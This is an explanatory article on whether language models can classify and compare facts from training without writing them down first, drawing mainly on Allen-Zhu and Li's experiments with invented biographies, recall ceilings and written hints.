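# Classifying and Comparing Stored Facts Without Chain-of-Thought Reasoning

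## What does it mean to use a stored fact without writing it down?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict what text comes next by training on large collections of text. In the process they also learn facts, such as birth dates, capital cities and atomic numbers. A model can state a fact on request and still fail to use it, for example to sort it into a category or check it against another fact. Some models that reliably give a person's date of birth fail when they must answer immediately whether the month was even-numbered, but answer correctly after writing the date down.

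*Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) uses about 100,000 invented people to test what small models can do with facts from their training text. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996. Was she born in an even month? Anyone who knows the date can silently work out that the answer is yes, because October is the tenth month and ten is even. Asking whether a model can do the same requires a rough idea of what happens between the end of the question and the word "Yes".

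### From the question to the answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose design Allen-Zhu and Li borrowed, has a single token for each month but needs several for most personal names. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in order. Each layer takes the lists from the layer below and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The main model in the biography experiments has 12 layers and lists of 768 numbers. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one new token. To write another, the model adds that token to its input and runs through the layers again.

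A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. Training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts its training text well. If the model produces "October" when someone asks about Anya's birthday, that is because training on her biography changed the weights in a way that makes "October" the likely next token. A stored fact is a fact that the weights hold from training, rather than an entry in a table.

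Most training happens in a long first stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often questions with their answers. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that uses less memory, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them.

A model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, distinguish memorising a text from being able to extract a fact from it. A model might correctly complete the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in" because it saw that sentence in training, yet be unable to answer when asked which city Lincoln was born in. In their experiments, whether a model could extract facts depended on whether it had seen varied rewordings of the same biography during pretraining. A test of whether a model can use a fact should therefore start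 with facts the model can at least state, not just facts stored in its weights.

Chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. It helps because whatever the model writes becomes input for the next forward pass. If the model first writes "October", every later pass can read that word, and the model only has to judge whether October is an even-numbered month. If it answers directly, with "Yes" as the first word, it must both find the month and judge it inside the network.

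How much a model can compute without writing anything down depends partly on serial depth, the number of computations that must happen one after another before it produces a token. A layer cannot use results from the layers above it, and the number of layers is fixed. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Longer step-by-step reasoning has to go through the chain of thought. Anya's question needs a lookup and a parity check, which does not sound like much, so failures on it are puzzling.

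### Recall, classification and comparison

Recall means stating a stored attribute when asked for it, as in answering "What is Anya's birth date?" Classification means assigning that attribute to a category. The simplest case is deciding whether the birth month is even or odd. A finer classification uses the remainder after dividing the month number by six, which is four for October. Asking for the month as a number from 1 to 12 is a borderline case, since each month has its own category and the number only restates the month's name. Allen-Zhu and Li treat it as rephrasing.

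Comparison means ranking or subtracting the same attribute of two entities. For example, Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg, another of the invented people, was born in September, so Anya's birth month is one later in the year. A model that answers directly, without writing down either month, has to find both, keep track of which belongs to whom, and compare them.

All of this concerns facts from training. If the prompt includes Anya's biography before the question, the model only has to read the month from the text. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) instead distinguishes cases by where the reasoning appears, using the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has reasoned out of context, presumably by joining two stored facts in its forward pass. A model that first writes that Swift was born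 in 1989 has put the intermediate step into the context, where it can read it. But a model can also use facts in the prompt to answer directly, so Anya's example requires separating where the facts come from and whether the model writes anything before answering.

How well a model answers directly depends a good deal on where the facts come from. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that GPT-4 could tell directly whether the sum of two numbers between 1 and 12 was even, so it could judge parity without writing out the sum. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, found a similar contrast with two-hop questions, in which the answer to one lookup is the subject of the next. When the prompt contained full lookup tables, and the problem and tables were repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 chained two or three lookups perfectly in a direct answer. On two-hop questions about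 stored facts, it did worse than the older Opus 4, which got 31% right. The comparison is a little unfair to stored facts, since a model with a table can match strings instead of recalling anything. Still, the results show that these models can take two steps without writing down the first.

### What else could explain the answer

Suppose a model wrongly answers that Anya was not born in an even month. It may have failed to use her birth date, or it may never have learned the date or what "even month" means. A correct answer is just as ambiguous. The model may have worked it out from the date, memorized the answer to the same question in training, or guessed, which succeeds half the time on a yes-or-no question.

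Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, sort most of these possibilities in a chart about whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year. They count a case as evidence about using knowledge only if the model infers the answer from the birth year and the meaning of "odd", or has both pieces and still gets the answer wrong. They exclude cases where the model lacks the year, lacks the meaning of "odd", or was previously exposed to an equivalent question. They argue that it is very hard to tell which case applies when a model was trained on the open internet. The chart does not include guessing, which needs separate treatment because it can be measured and subtracted but not eliminated.

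Ignorance of the fact is the easiest of these to check, by asking for the date first, but the check has to use the same conditions as the classification test. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it within its original surrounding passage. It counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse (for example, asking which band first played at a venue when the source names the band first). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning before the answer they failed to recall 25–33%. That standard is strict, and a plain question about a birth date would produce a lower failure rate. The effect of reasoning is still relevant to such questions, since it recovered 40–65% of the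 facts that models had encoded but did not know directly. An experimenter who measures recall with reasoning switched on and classification with it switched off will therefore blame classification for some failures of recall. Multiple-choice checks also overstate recall, because models did as well on reverse questions as on forward ones when they only had to pick the answer from a list, but did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce it.

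Holding out entities addresses two of the rival explanations at once. In the biography experiment, the model trains on everyone's biography but on even-month questions about only some of the people, and it is tested on the rest. If Anya is in the test group, the model has read that she was born on October 2, 1996 but has never seen a question about whether her birth month is even, so a right answer cannot be a memory of that question. The model has also practised the same question on thousands of other people, which gives it ample opportunity to learn what the question means. Its scores on those people would reveal little, since a model can reach 100% on them by memorising the answers.

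Nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can arrange their pretraining like this. Researchers can instead fine-tune an existing model on invented facts, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did with four models, including GPT-4o. Because the entities are made up for the experiment, the internet holds no answers about them. But facts learned in fine-tuning seem to behave differently from facts learned in pretraining, and models combine them less successfully. Researchers can also ask about real facts in combinations so odd that nobody is likely to have written them down. Evans concedes that even then, researchers often do not know for sure whether a model reasoned or remembered the answer.

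The score a model can get by guessing depends on the question. Even and odd birth months are equally common among the invented people, so guessing whether a month is even or odd yields 50%. When the question is whether one person was born in a later month than another, "No" is correct more often than "Yes". Two random months coincide one time in twelve, which makes the answer "No", and the other eleven twelfths split equally. Always answering "No" therefore scores 11/24 + 2/24 = 13/24, or 54.2%, so a result of 55% is no evidence that a model can compare months. When the task is to subtract one month from another, the most common answer is zero, with probability 1/12, and the baseline is 8.3%. Balancing the questions so that "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often removes the advantage of always answering "No". Using questions with many possible answers lowers the baseline, and Greenblatt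 designed his so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Neither method removes shortcuts in data about real people, where a name or an occupation can hint at a century.

### Making sure the answer is direct

A test of direct answers also requires that the model write nothing before it answers, which has become harder to guarantee. Many current models generate reasoning tokens, a chain of thought that the user may never see. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes these tokens as additional to the ordinary input and output. Anthropic does not return the raw chain of thought for two of its 2026 models, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. If such a model replies only "Yes", it may have first written "October is month 10" in its hidden reasoning, in which case the reply is not evidence about direct answers.

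The problem does not arise with small models trained from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li gave theirs special tokens that control whether it writes the attribute first or answers at once. With a commercial model, the experimenter has to use whatever controls the company offers. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) instructed models to "answer immediately" with no words or reasoning. Where the software allowed it, he also began the reply with "Answer:", so that the next token had to be the answer. Some of his prompts also contained filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. These give the model more positions to compute at but contain no intermediate result to read back, so an answer after filler still counts as direct.

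Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt began its replies in the same way and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. He says there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, which would inflate its scores. The newest models can't be tested this way. OpenAI rejects requests to run GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol with no reasoning, and Anthropic keeps thinking permanently on in Claude Fable 5.2 and returns an error if a user tries to begin the reply. At the end of 2026, outside researchers who want direct answers without any reasoning have to use older models or models they can run themselves.

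### The recall ceiling

Even a model that makes perfect use of what it recalls will get some questions wrong, because it does not recall everything. The recall ceiling is the score such a model would reach, and it is a fairer standard than 100%.

Let *r* be the share of people whose birth month the model can state in a direct answer, and *c* the chance level. Ask the even-month question about 100 people, with *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5. The model recalls 90 of the months and, by assumption, classifies all 90 correctly. On the other ten it guesses, and gets five. The total is 95. In general:

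ceiling for one fact = *r* + (1 − *r*)*c*

A comparison needs two facts. If recalling one person's month is independent of recalling the other's, the model has both with probability *r*² and guesses otherwise:

ceiling for two facts = *r*² + (1 − *r*²)*c*

At the same values this comes to 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.905. So a model that is no worse at comparing than at classifying should still score four or five points lower on comparisons, only because each comparison requires recalling two facts. The difference grows as recall falls to *r* = 0.7, where the ceilings are 0.85 for classification and 0.745 for comparison.

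Allen-Zhu and Li use the same arithmetic to account for scores when the model writes the attribute before its answer. In one run, the model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time, giving a predicted score of 95.5% on the even-month question; it scored 94.2%. For subtraction of two months, with 78.1% of months correct and a chance level of 8.3%, the predicted score was 64.2% and the actual score was 61.5%. Both predictions were within three points of the actual scores.

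A direct-answer score well below the ceiling means that the model is failing on facts it can state. For a rough estimate of how many facts it uses, suppose the model recalls 90 months in 100 but scores only 60% on the even-month question. If it uses *k* of the facts and guesses on the rest, then *k* + (100 − *k*)/2 = 60, so it uses 20 of the 90 months it recalls. In the extreme case, *k* is zero. The models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* recalled the single facts perfectly, so their ceiling was 100%, but their direct answers to two-hop questions stayed at chance. Either too few layers or too little practice would produce a low score, so we can't tell the cause from the score alone.

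The independence assumption matters less when recall is high. Calderon and colleagues found that the gap in recall between popular and obscure facts often exceeded 25%, so when a test pairs celebrities with celebrities, the model will recall both facts in more than *r*² of the pairs. But with *r* = 0.9, the share of pairs where the model has both facts must lie between 0.8 and 0.9 however recall clusters, which puts the ceiling between 0.90 and 0.95. With *r* = 0.7, the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.85, so it is worth counting the pairs where the model recalled both facts.

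The assumption that a model performs at chance whenever recall fails is less safe for comparisons. Suppose the model recalls that Anya's month is October but cannot recall Sabrina's. Nine of the twelve months are earlier than October, so "Yes, later" is a good guess. Averaged over all months, a model that knows one of the two and guesses sensibly is right 75% of the time. Counting those cases raises the two-fact ceiling at *r* = 0.9 from 0.905 to 0.95. Vague knowledge can also help with questions about real people, since a model that cannot recall the exact year of a medieval king's birth can still rank him before a film star. A model that guesses well can therefore beat the formula, so a score at or slightly above it does not prove that the model looked up both facts.

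*r* also depends on the assumption that a month the model can state in reply to "What is Anya's birth date?" is equally available when the question is whether the month was even. Calderon and colleagues found that recall gets worse as questions depart from the form in which the model learned the fact. Some of the shortfall on a classification question could therefore come from the model failing to recall the month because the wording is unfamiliar, rather than recalling it and failing to classify it. Practice with the same wording on questions about other people reduces this worry, though the score alone cannot distinguish the two failures.

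## Can a model with perfect recall classify and compare what it recalls?

The biography experiment largely controls for recall. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model that could state nearly every invented person's birth date, then fine-tuned it to say directly whether the birth month was even. On people left out of the fine-tuning, the model answered correctly 60.4% of the time after training on 2,500 examples and 95.3% after training on 50,000. It could therefore learn to classify a stored month, but reaching the higher accuracy took thousands of times more examples than there are months. Accuracy was much lower on other questions in the experiment, and on one of them the main model never scored meaningfully above chance.

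### The invented people

A program randomly assigned each of the 100,000 people a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a work city. It chose from 100 majors and 300 universities, for example, and spread birth dates evenly over 200 years, 12 months and 28 days. The draws were independent, except that the employer determines the work city. A person's name or university therefore gives no clue to the birth month, which rules out the shortcuts that real biographies offer. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapted the same dataset partly because researchers can measure recall separately from reasoning when a model cannot derive one fact from another.

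Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence uses one of about 50 templates for that attribute. The model in the classification experiments read five biographies of every person, each with different wording and sentence order. In Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li found that reading five varied biographies per person instead of one raised recall of held-out people's attributes from 9.7% to 96.6%. Recall was close to 100% for birth date and 98% for major, the two attributes that matter most here.

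They also looked for the facts inside the network. They took the list of numbers in the model's last layer just before the first attribute in a biography, when the model had read little more than the name, and trained a simple classifier to predict all six attributes from it. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier was right almost every time. For birth dates it only had to predict the first token, the month, so the month was available as soon as the model had read the name. With one biography per person, a classifier at an early position got the employer right about 2% of the time, even though the model had memorised the text.

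The month is the easiest part of the date to retrieve because it comes first in the biographies, which write dates as "October 2, 1996". In slides for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Allen-Zhu and Li give an example of a model that states full birth dates perfectly but gets only 20% right when asked for the year alone. Recall of the day of the month was 82.3%. Asking whether the birth month is even avoids the added difficulty of retrieving a later part of the date.

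Any person answering the question would know that October is the tenth month, but the model's pretraining text consisted entirely of biographies and didn't include that fact. The even months are therefore an arbitrary set of six words to the model, and it has to learn the set from the practice questions. The questions about majors are arbitrary by design. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each major a "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, with Computer Science at 0, Communications at 28 and Music at 99, and asked about the scores.

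### The practice questions

Allen-Zhu and Li set aside 50,000 people for testing and drew practice groups of 2,500 to 50,000 from the rest. They fine-tuned with LoRA, in which the correction to a weight matrix *W* is the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *αAB*

A 768 by 768 matrix has about 590,000 entries, while a correction with *A* and *B* only 16 wide has about 25,000 trainable numbers (*α* is fixed). They corrected the matrices that control what each position looks for in earlier tokens and what information it takes from them. They also made a larger correction to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers.

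Such small corrections seem to leave enough room for learning. Allen-Zhu and Li report that adjusting all the weights worked even worse, and that the same small corrections were enough for the model to reach 99% on one of the tasks below. Replacing "Yes" with a full sentence made no noticeable difference, nor did padding the answer with the word "dot" four times before it.

Every fine-tuning run lasted 50,000 steps, so a larger practice group meant more different people rather than longer training.

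A learner that can already recall a person's birth month only has to learn whether the answer is yes or no for each of the 12 months. If people arrive in random order, it takes about 37 of them on average to see every month at least once, and about 520 to see every one of 100 majors. A practice group of 2,500 includes about 200 people born in each month, so the model's 60.4% result is not due to a lack of examples for any month.

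A more likely reason is that the model can get the practice questions right by memorising an answer for each name, without using the month. Once it has memorised 2,500 answers, learning what the people with the same answer have in common would do little to improve its answers to those questions. Memorising becomes harder as the group grows, which would explain why adding people helps so much, though the experiment does not test this directly.

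### Renaming a month is easier than sorting it

A low score after practice on 2,500 people could still be partly due to poor recall, since the near-perfect recall scores come from models that practised recall questions about half of all the people. When Allen-Zhu and Li had the model with the smaller amount of practice write the month before its answer, it got the month right for only 64.5% of the test group.

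The relabelling questions help to separate the difficulty of finding the month in response to a new question from the difficulty of merging months into classes. Giving the month as a number requires the model to find the month but not to merge any. Giving the remainder after dividing that number by six merges two months into each class, and saying whether the number is even merges six. If merging added no difficulty, the model should do equally well on all three questions after correcting for guessing.

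Running the recall-ceiling arithmetic backwards, from a raw score *s* and a chance level *c*, gives the share *u* of people for whom the model used the fact:

*u* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

For even months at 10,000 people, the corrected score is (0.759 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 51.8%. The table gives raw scores for direct answers, with corrected scores in brackets.

| People in practice group | Month as a number, 12 classes | Month mod 6, 6 classes | Even month, 2 classes |
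|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 51.5% (47.1%) | 42.1% (30.5%) | 60.4% (20.8%) |
| 5,000 | 74.2% (71.9%) | 55.6% (46.7%) | 67.3% (34.6%) |
| 10,000 | 91.6% (90.8%) | 76.4% (71.7%) | 75.9% (51.8%) |
| 25,000 | 97.9% (97.7%) | 91.9% (90.3%) | 86.4% (72.8%) |
| 50,000 | 99.4% (99.3%) | 98.2% (97.8%) | 95.3% (90.6%) |

In every row, the corrected score falls as the classes get larger. This is less clear in the raw scores, where mod 6 and even months look equally hard at 10,000 people. To reach a corrected score of about 72%, the model needs 5,000 people to number the months, 10,000 for mod 6 and 25,000 for even months.

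The model that practised numbering months on 10,000 people was right 91.6% of the time. Anyone could answer the even-month question correctly about 95% of the time by checking whether that model's answers were even. But the model that practised the even-month question itself, on the same number of people, scored 75.9%. So this amount of practice was enough for the model to retrieve the month in response to a new question, but not to learn to classify it reliably as even or odd.

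The results for majors are stronger evidence of the same point. In these tasks, the model answers with a major's luckiness score, or with the score's remainder after division by 20 or by 5.

| People in practice group | Luckiness score, 100 classes | Luckiness mod 20, 20 classes | Luckiness mod 5, 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30.1% (29.4%) | 9.6% (4.8%) | 23.6% (4.5%) |
| 25,000 | 79.3% (79.1%) | 22.6% (18.5%) | 24.6% (5.8%) |
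| 50,000 | 91.7% (91.6%) | 33.4% (29.9%) | 31.6% (14.5%) |

With 50,000 people in the practice group, the model can give the exact score for more than 90% of people, but it does little better than guessing when asked for the remainder after dividing that score by five.

Merged answers carry less information, which could explain most of the gap for months but not the gap for majors. An answer that picks out one of 12 months carries about 3.6 bits and a yes or no carries one, so a learner might need 3.6 times as many people with yes or no answers. The actual ratio is between four and five. For majors, an answer in 100 classes carries about 6.6 bits and an answer in five classes about 2.3, so 50,000 people with mod 5 answers supply nearly twice as much information as 10,000 people with full scores. The corrected result is still half as good, at 14.5% against 29.4%, so something about merging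 the majors makes the task harder beyond the loss of information.

Renaming may be easy because it changes so little of what the model already does. A model that is ready to produce "October" can produce "10" by swapping one word for another at the end. Sorting requires the model to map six different months to the same answer or, for majors, 20 unrelated subjects.

Research on image classifiers offers a partial parallel. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) proves, for a simplified setting, that a network trained on easy images with coarse labels will almost never learn the features that tell the subclasses apart, even with as much data and training time as is practical. Training with fine labels does teach those features. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) adds that the benefit depends on how the coarse task groups the fine classes. Separating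 animals from vehicles doesn't require the boundary between cats and dogs, but a grouping that puts cats and dogs in different classes does. The paper predicts that fine labels will help most when the coarse task needs most of the fine boundaries. Luckiness mod 5 is such a grouping, since it scatters the majors over five classes without regard to subject. The parallel is limited because the biography model had already learned to tell months and majors apart before it saw any merged answers, so it had to learn to use those distinctions rather than discover them as the image networks had to.

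### Comparing two people

Comparison was harder for the main model than classification. The table gives the model's direct answers to four questions: whether one person's birth month is later than another's, how many months apart they are, whether one person's major is luckier than another's, and how much luckier it is.

| Question | Chance | 10,000 people | 25,000 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
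| Later month? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 85.6% |
| Difference in months | 8.3% | 18.8% | 46.7% | 67.2% |
| Luckier major? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

With practice groups of only 2,500 people, both month scores were slightly below chance, at 53.7% for ranking and 7.0% for subtraction.

The table lists the number of people, and even 2,500 people make more than six million ordered pairs, so the model had plenty of comparisons to practise on. Imperfect recall can't explain the results for majors either. With 98% recall, the highest possible accuracy on questions that require two facts is 98% for ranking majors and 96% for subtracting their scores, but the model reached only 53.9% and 1.1%.

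The scores for months rise, but a model that guesses sensibly from only one of the two months is right 75% of the time. The 75.6% at 25,000 people therefore does not show that the model looked up both months, though the 85.6% at 50,000 is too high for this shortcut to explain.

Subtraction is a stricter test than ranking because knowing only one month leaves twelve equally likely differences, so a model that recalls just one can only guess. The model's score of 46.7% at 25,000 people therefore means that it often found both months and combined them correctly before it wrote anything. That makes the score more impressive than the higher one for ranking.

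Allen-Zhu and Li also asked about the day of the month, which has 28 possible values. After practice on 50,000 people, the main model scored 56.7% at ranking days, where chance is 51.8%, and 4.0% at subtracting them, where chance is 3.6%. Its weaker recall of the day limits ranking accuracy to about 84%, still far above the actual score.

### Practice at recall, and a different design

To see whether practice in stating facts helps a model use them, Allen-Zhu and Li repeated every test with a model they had already fine-tuned on recall questions such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" It made little difference in most cases. At 50,000 people, the score for even months went from 95.3% to 96.3%, and the score for ranking majors went from 53.9% to 53.6%.

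Their summary describes the difference as minimal, but it leaves out some exceptions. With prior practice, the score for subtracting months rose from 67.2% to 78.1%, but the score for stating the luckiness of a major, at 10,000 people, fell from 30.1% to 8.9%. The tables give one number for each setting and no measure of how much repeated runs would vary, so it is hard to know how meaningful either change is.

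They then repeated the experiment with a model of the same size built on Meta's Llama design. They describe the results as "almost identical", which is accurate for the overall pattern and for comparing majors. With 50,000 people, the Llama model scored 54.6% at ranking majors and 1.0% at subtracting their scores. Merging also hurt it in the same way. The model gave the full luckiness score correctly for 70.5% of people and the remainder after division by five for 30.6%.

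The Llama model learned the even-month task faster than the GPT-2 design, reaching 86.3% at 10,000 people compared with 75.9%. It was much worse at ranking months, scoring 64.3% at 50,000 people compared with 85.6%. Prior practice at recall raised that 64.3% to 82.9%, the largest gain in the Llama results. A fixed limit on what 12 layers can compute would not explain this gain, since the number of layers stayed the same, so at least part of the model's difficulty with ranking months came from how it was trained.

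### Five million people

The largest run used a 24-layer model with the Mistral architecture, about 5.5 times the size of the main model. Allen-Zhu and Li invented five million people for it and varied the wording and order of their biographies as much as the templates allowed. The practice groups ranged from 50,000 to 2.5 million people. This run tested only comparisons of days and majors, not classification.

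| Question | Chance | 50,000 people | 250,000 people | 1 million people | 2.5 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later day of the month? | 51.8% | 66.7% | 74.6% | 82.3% | 87.0% |
| Difference in days | 3.6% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 35.1% | 49.9% |
| Luckier major? | 50.5% | 51.4% | 52.8% | 63.8% | 69.7% |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

With prior practice at recall, the scores at 2.5 million people were 88.0%, 51.6%, 73.0% and 3.8%.

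Allen-Zhu and Li's description of their main results does not match these numbers. They write that ranking 100 majors "barely outperforms random" even with 2.5 million training samples, but the accuracies in their table are 69.7% and 73.0%, about 20 points above chance. The description fits only the subtraction scores, and even there the 3.8% is nearly four times chance. The mistake may come from treating ranking and subtraction as one task. In a note under their main table, they cite an accuracy of 1% for comparing majors, which is the score for subtraction. In the caption to the Mistral table, they correctly identify subtraction as the failure.

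The 2025 ICLR version does not correct this. Allen-Zhu and Li still write there that accuracy at comparing 100 options is "barely random guess" after 2.5 million samples. That version is an extended abstract that omits the tables and refers readers to the full paper for technical details, so someone who reads only the abstract cannot find the higher scores.

Allen-Zhu and Li's conference slides simplify the results further. They put the accuracy of direct answers about even months at 50%, the same as guessing, while the scores in the paper range from 60.4% to 95.3%. The same slide lists 25,000 samples as enough to classify 12 months with high accuracy, but the paper's introduction uses that number as an example of training after which models still fail. The score at that size was 86.4%, which could support either description. The slide also says that classifying 100 objects requires 2.5 million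 samples, although the tables contain no classification run of that size.

Still, the best score for ranking majors, 73.0%, does not prove that the model compared them. A model could score 75% by knowing one of the two majors and guessing sensibly, as with months, or by having a rough idea of both, for example whether each belongs to the luckier half. Allen-Zhu and Li are wrong to call the result barely better than chance, but they may be right that the model had not learned to look up two majors and compare them.

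### Slow learning or inability

The results for months are evidence of inefficient learning. A model that correctly classifies 95.3% of people it has never been asked about can do the task in one forward pass. So can a model that subtracts two months correctly two times out of three, since chance is one in twelve. But the model needed training examples about tens of thousands of people to learn the even-month question, while a learner that used the stored month from the beginning would need only a few dozen.

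The results for sorting majors into five classes are harder to interpret. The corrected score rose from 4.5% at 10,000 people to 14.5% at 50,000, which suggests that the model was starting to learn. The tables don't show whether it would have reached 90% with a million people, because Allen-Zhu and Li did not run that test.

Subtracting luckiness scores is the only task the models seem unable to do, and the results for subtracting days are a reason to be cautious about that conclusion too. At 50,000 people, the Mistral model scored 4.4% at subtracting days, with chance at 3.6%. An experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that the model could not do it, but at 2.5 million people, the same design scored 49.9%. Subtraction scores seem to stay flat as the number of people grows and then rise, with the rise starting later when there are more possible values. The main model was clearly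 above chance at subtracting months by 10,000 people, and the Mistral model was clearly above chance at subtracting days by 250,000.

Two months can form 144 ordered pairs, two days 784, and two majors 10,000. If the number of people needed grew only in proportion to the number of pairs, majors would need about 13 times as many people as days, or more than three million. This rough estimate draws on two different models, but it suggests that accuracy would start to rise only with more people than the largest practice group had. The 3.8% that the model reached with prior practice at recall might be an early sign of that rise.

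The length of training is another reason for doubt. Allen-Zhu and Li report training for 50,000 steps of 48 sequences each, or 2.4 million sequences. With 2.5 million people to practise on, the model may have seen many of them only a few times, depending on how many questions fitted into a sequence. Training lasted much longer in later experiments where small models did learn to compare stored facts directly. The model scored 1.2% after one training run of this length, so it had not learned to subtract luckiness scores, but some setting of the weights in a 24-layer network might still do it.

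## What changes when the model states the fact first?

The main model subtracts luckiness scores with about 1% accuracy when it answers directly and 98.4% accuracy when it first writes down the two majors. Allen-Zhu and Li call the written attribute a hint. When asked how much luckier Anya's major is than Sabrina's, the model writes "Communications; Music" and then the answer, −71. The hint leaves out the luckiness scores, 28 and 99, so the model must still recall both from its weights and subtract them without writing them down.

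### Practice with and without hints

Allen-Zhu and Li used the same people, questions and 50,000 training steps as in the direct-answer runs, but put a hint before the answer in about half of the practice questions. They then tested the model both with and without hints. The model had to produce its own hints for the test group, and some were wrong. The table gives scores for runs with 50,000 people in the practice group.

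| Question | Practised without hints, direct answer | Practised with hints, direct answer | Practised with hints, hint written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even month? | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Later month? | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Difference in months | 67.2% | 63.0% | 95.4% |
| Luckiness mod 5 | 31.6% | 34.2% | 99.3% |
| Luckier major? | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

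The last two scores in each row come from the same weights. When ranking majors, the model scored 55.0% if it answered directly and 99.6% if it wrote the two majors first, with no other difference between the two conditions.

With hints, the model also needs to practise on fewer people. On even months, it scored 77.8% with hints after practising on 2,500 people, slightly more than the 75.9% it scored when answering directly after 10,000. For luckiness mod 5, it scored 86.4% with hints after 10,000 people, but only 31.6% when answering directly after 50,000.

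Practice with hinted questions hardly teaches a model to answer questions about majors without hints, and no amount of it brought those direct answers close to the scores with hints. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that hints in training do not improve direct answers at all, which slightly overstates the result. When the question was whether a month is even, practice with hints raised the direct score by four to five points at every size up to 25,000 people (from 86.4% to 91.1% at that size), even though only half of the practice was on direct answers. The Llama model gained more at ranking months, rising from 64.3% to 73.8% at 50,000 people. But the main model got worse at subtracting months.

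### The errors that remain

A model that uses written attributes perfectly should answer incorrectly only when it writes the wrong attribute. The recall ceiling tests this, with *r* set to the accuracy of the hints. The table extends Allen-Zhu and Li's calculations for even months and month differences to other questions, after practice on 10,000 people.

| Question | Hints correct | Ceiling | Score with hints |
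|---|---|---|---|
| Even month? | 91.0% | 95.5% | 94.2% |
| Luckiness mod 5 | 84.5% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Later month? | 82.7% | 85.5% | 87.7% |
| Difference in months | 78.1% | 64.2% | 61.5% |
| Luckier major? | 86.2% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Difference in luckiness | 82.5% | 68.4% | 21.6% |

Five of the six scores are within three points of the ceiling, so most remaining errors are recall errors. Both ranking scores are slightly above the ceiling, probably because one correct hint is often enough for a good guess.

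The score for subtracting luckiness is far too low for recall errors alone to explain. The step after the hint is hard because the model has to learn 100 scores from examples that give only differences. During practice, the model may also have bypassed the hints by learning something about the luckiness of each of the 10,000 names, which wouldn't help with new people. The tables don't show whether it did. Increasing the number of people to 50,000 fixed the problem, and the model scored 98.4% against a ceiling of 98.6%.

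So 12 layers are enough to produce the difference between two majors' scores when the majors are written out. The model could be subtracting, or it could have memorised an answer for each of the 10,000 ordered pairs of majors. Either way, it fails to answer directly when it also has to find the majors.

Hints help even where recall is poor. In the subtraction task, the model wrote the correct day of the month for only 68.1% of people, which puts the ceiling on its accuracy at 48.3%. It scored 45.0% with hints and 4.0% when answering directly. The larger Mistral model, after practice on 2.5 million people, scored 78.9% with hints and 1.2% without them at subtracting luckiness scores, where the ceiling was 82.4%.

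### Parts of a fact, and their order

Writing something first can also help a model answer questions that require no classification or comparison. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned models on questions about part of a person's birth date, or about two attributes at once, for half of the people and tested them on the rest. A model that can state a full birth date may still fail to give the year alone, probably because in pretraining it only had to predict the year after seeing the month and day.

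The order of two attributes could also matter. In one version of the biographies, the company a person worked for always came before the city where they worked. A model trained on these was nearly perfect when asked for the company and then the city, but much worse when asked for them in the reverse order. This makes sense if the model had learned to get the city from the company it had just read. To give the city first, it would then have to look up the person's company and then that company's city, without writing anything in between. When the sentences were shuffled in pretraining, the model was nearly perfect in both orders.

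Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, found a similar pattern in ordinary prose. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to memorise Wikipedia paragraphs, then gave it a paragraph's title and asked for one sentence by its number. It reproduced 34.5% of the sentences exactly, and most of those were opening sentences. When it recited the whole paragraph first, it reproduced 98.5%. When the sentences were shuffled during training, it reproduced 97.0% without reciting first.

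Reciting also raised the model's score on questions about the paragraphs from 26.7% to 59.7% when the prompt included the right title. When the prompt included the title of another paragraph chosen at random, reciting lowered the score from 20.7% to 16.0%.

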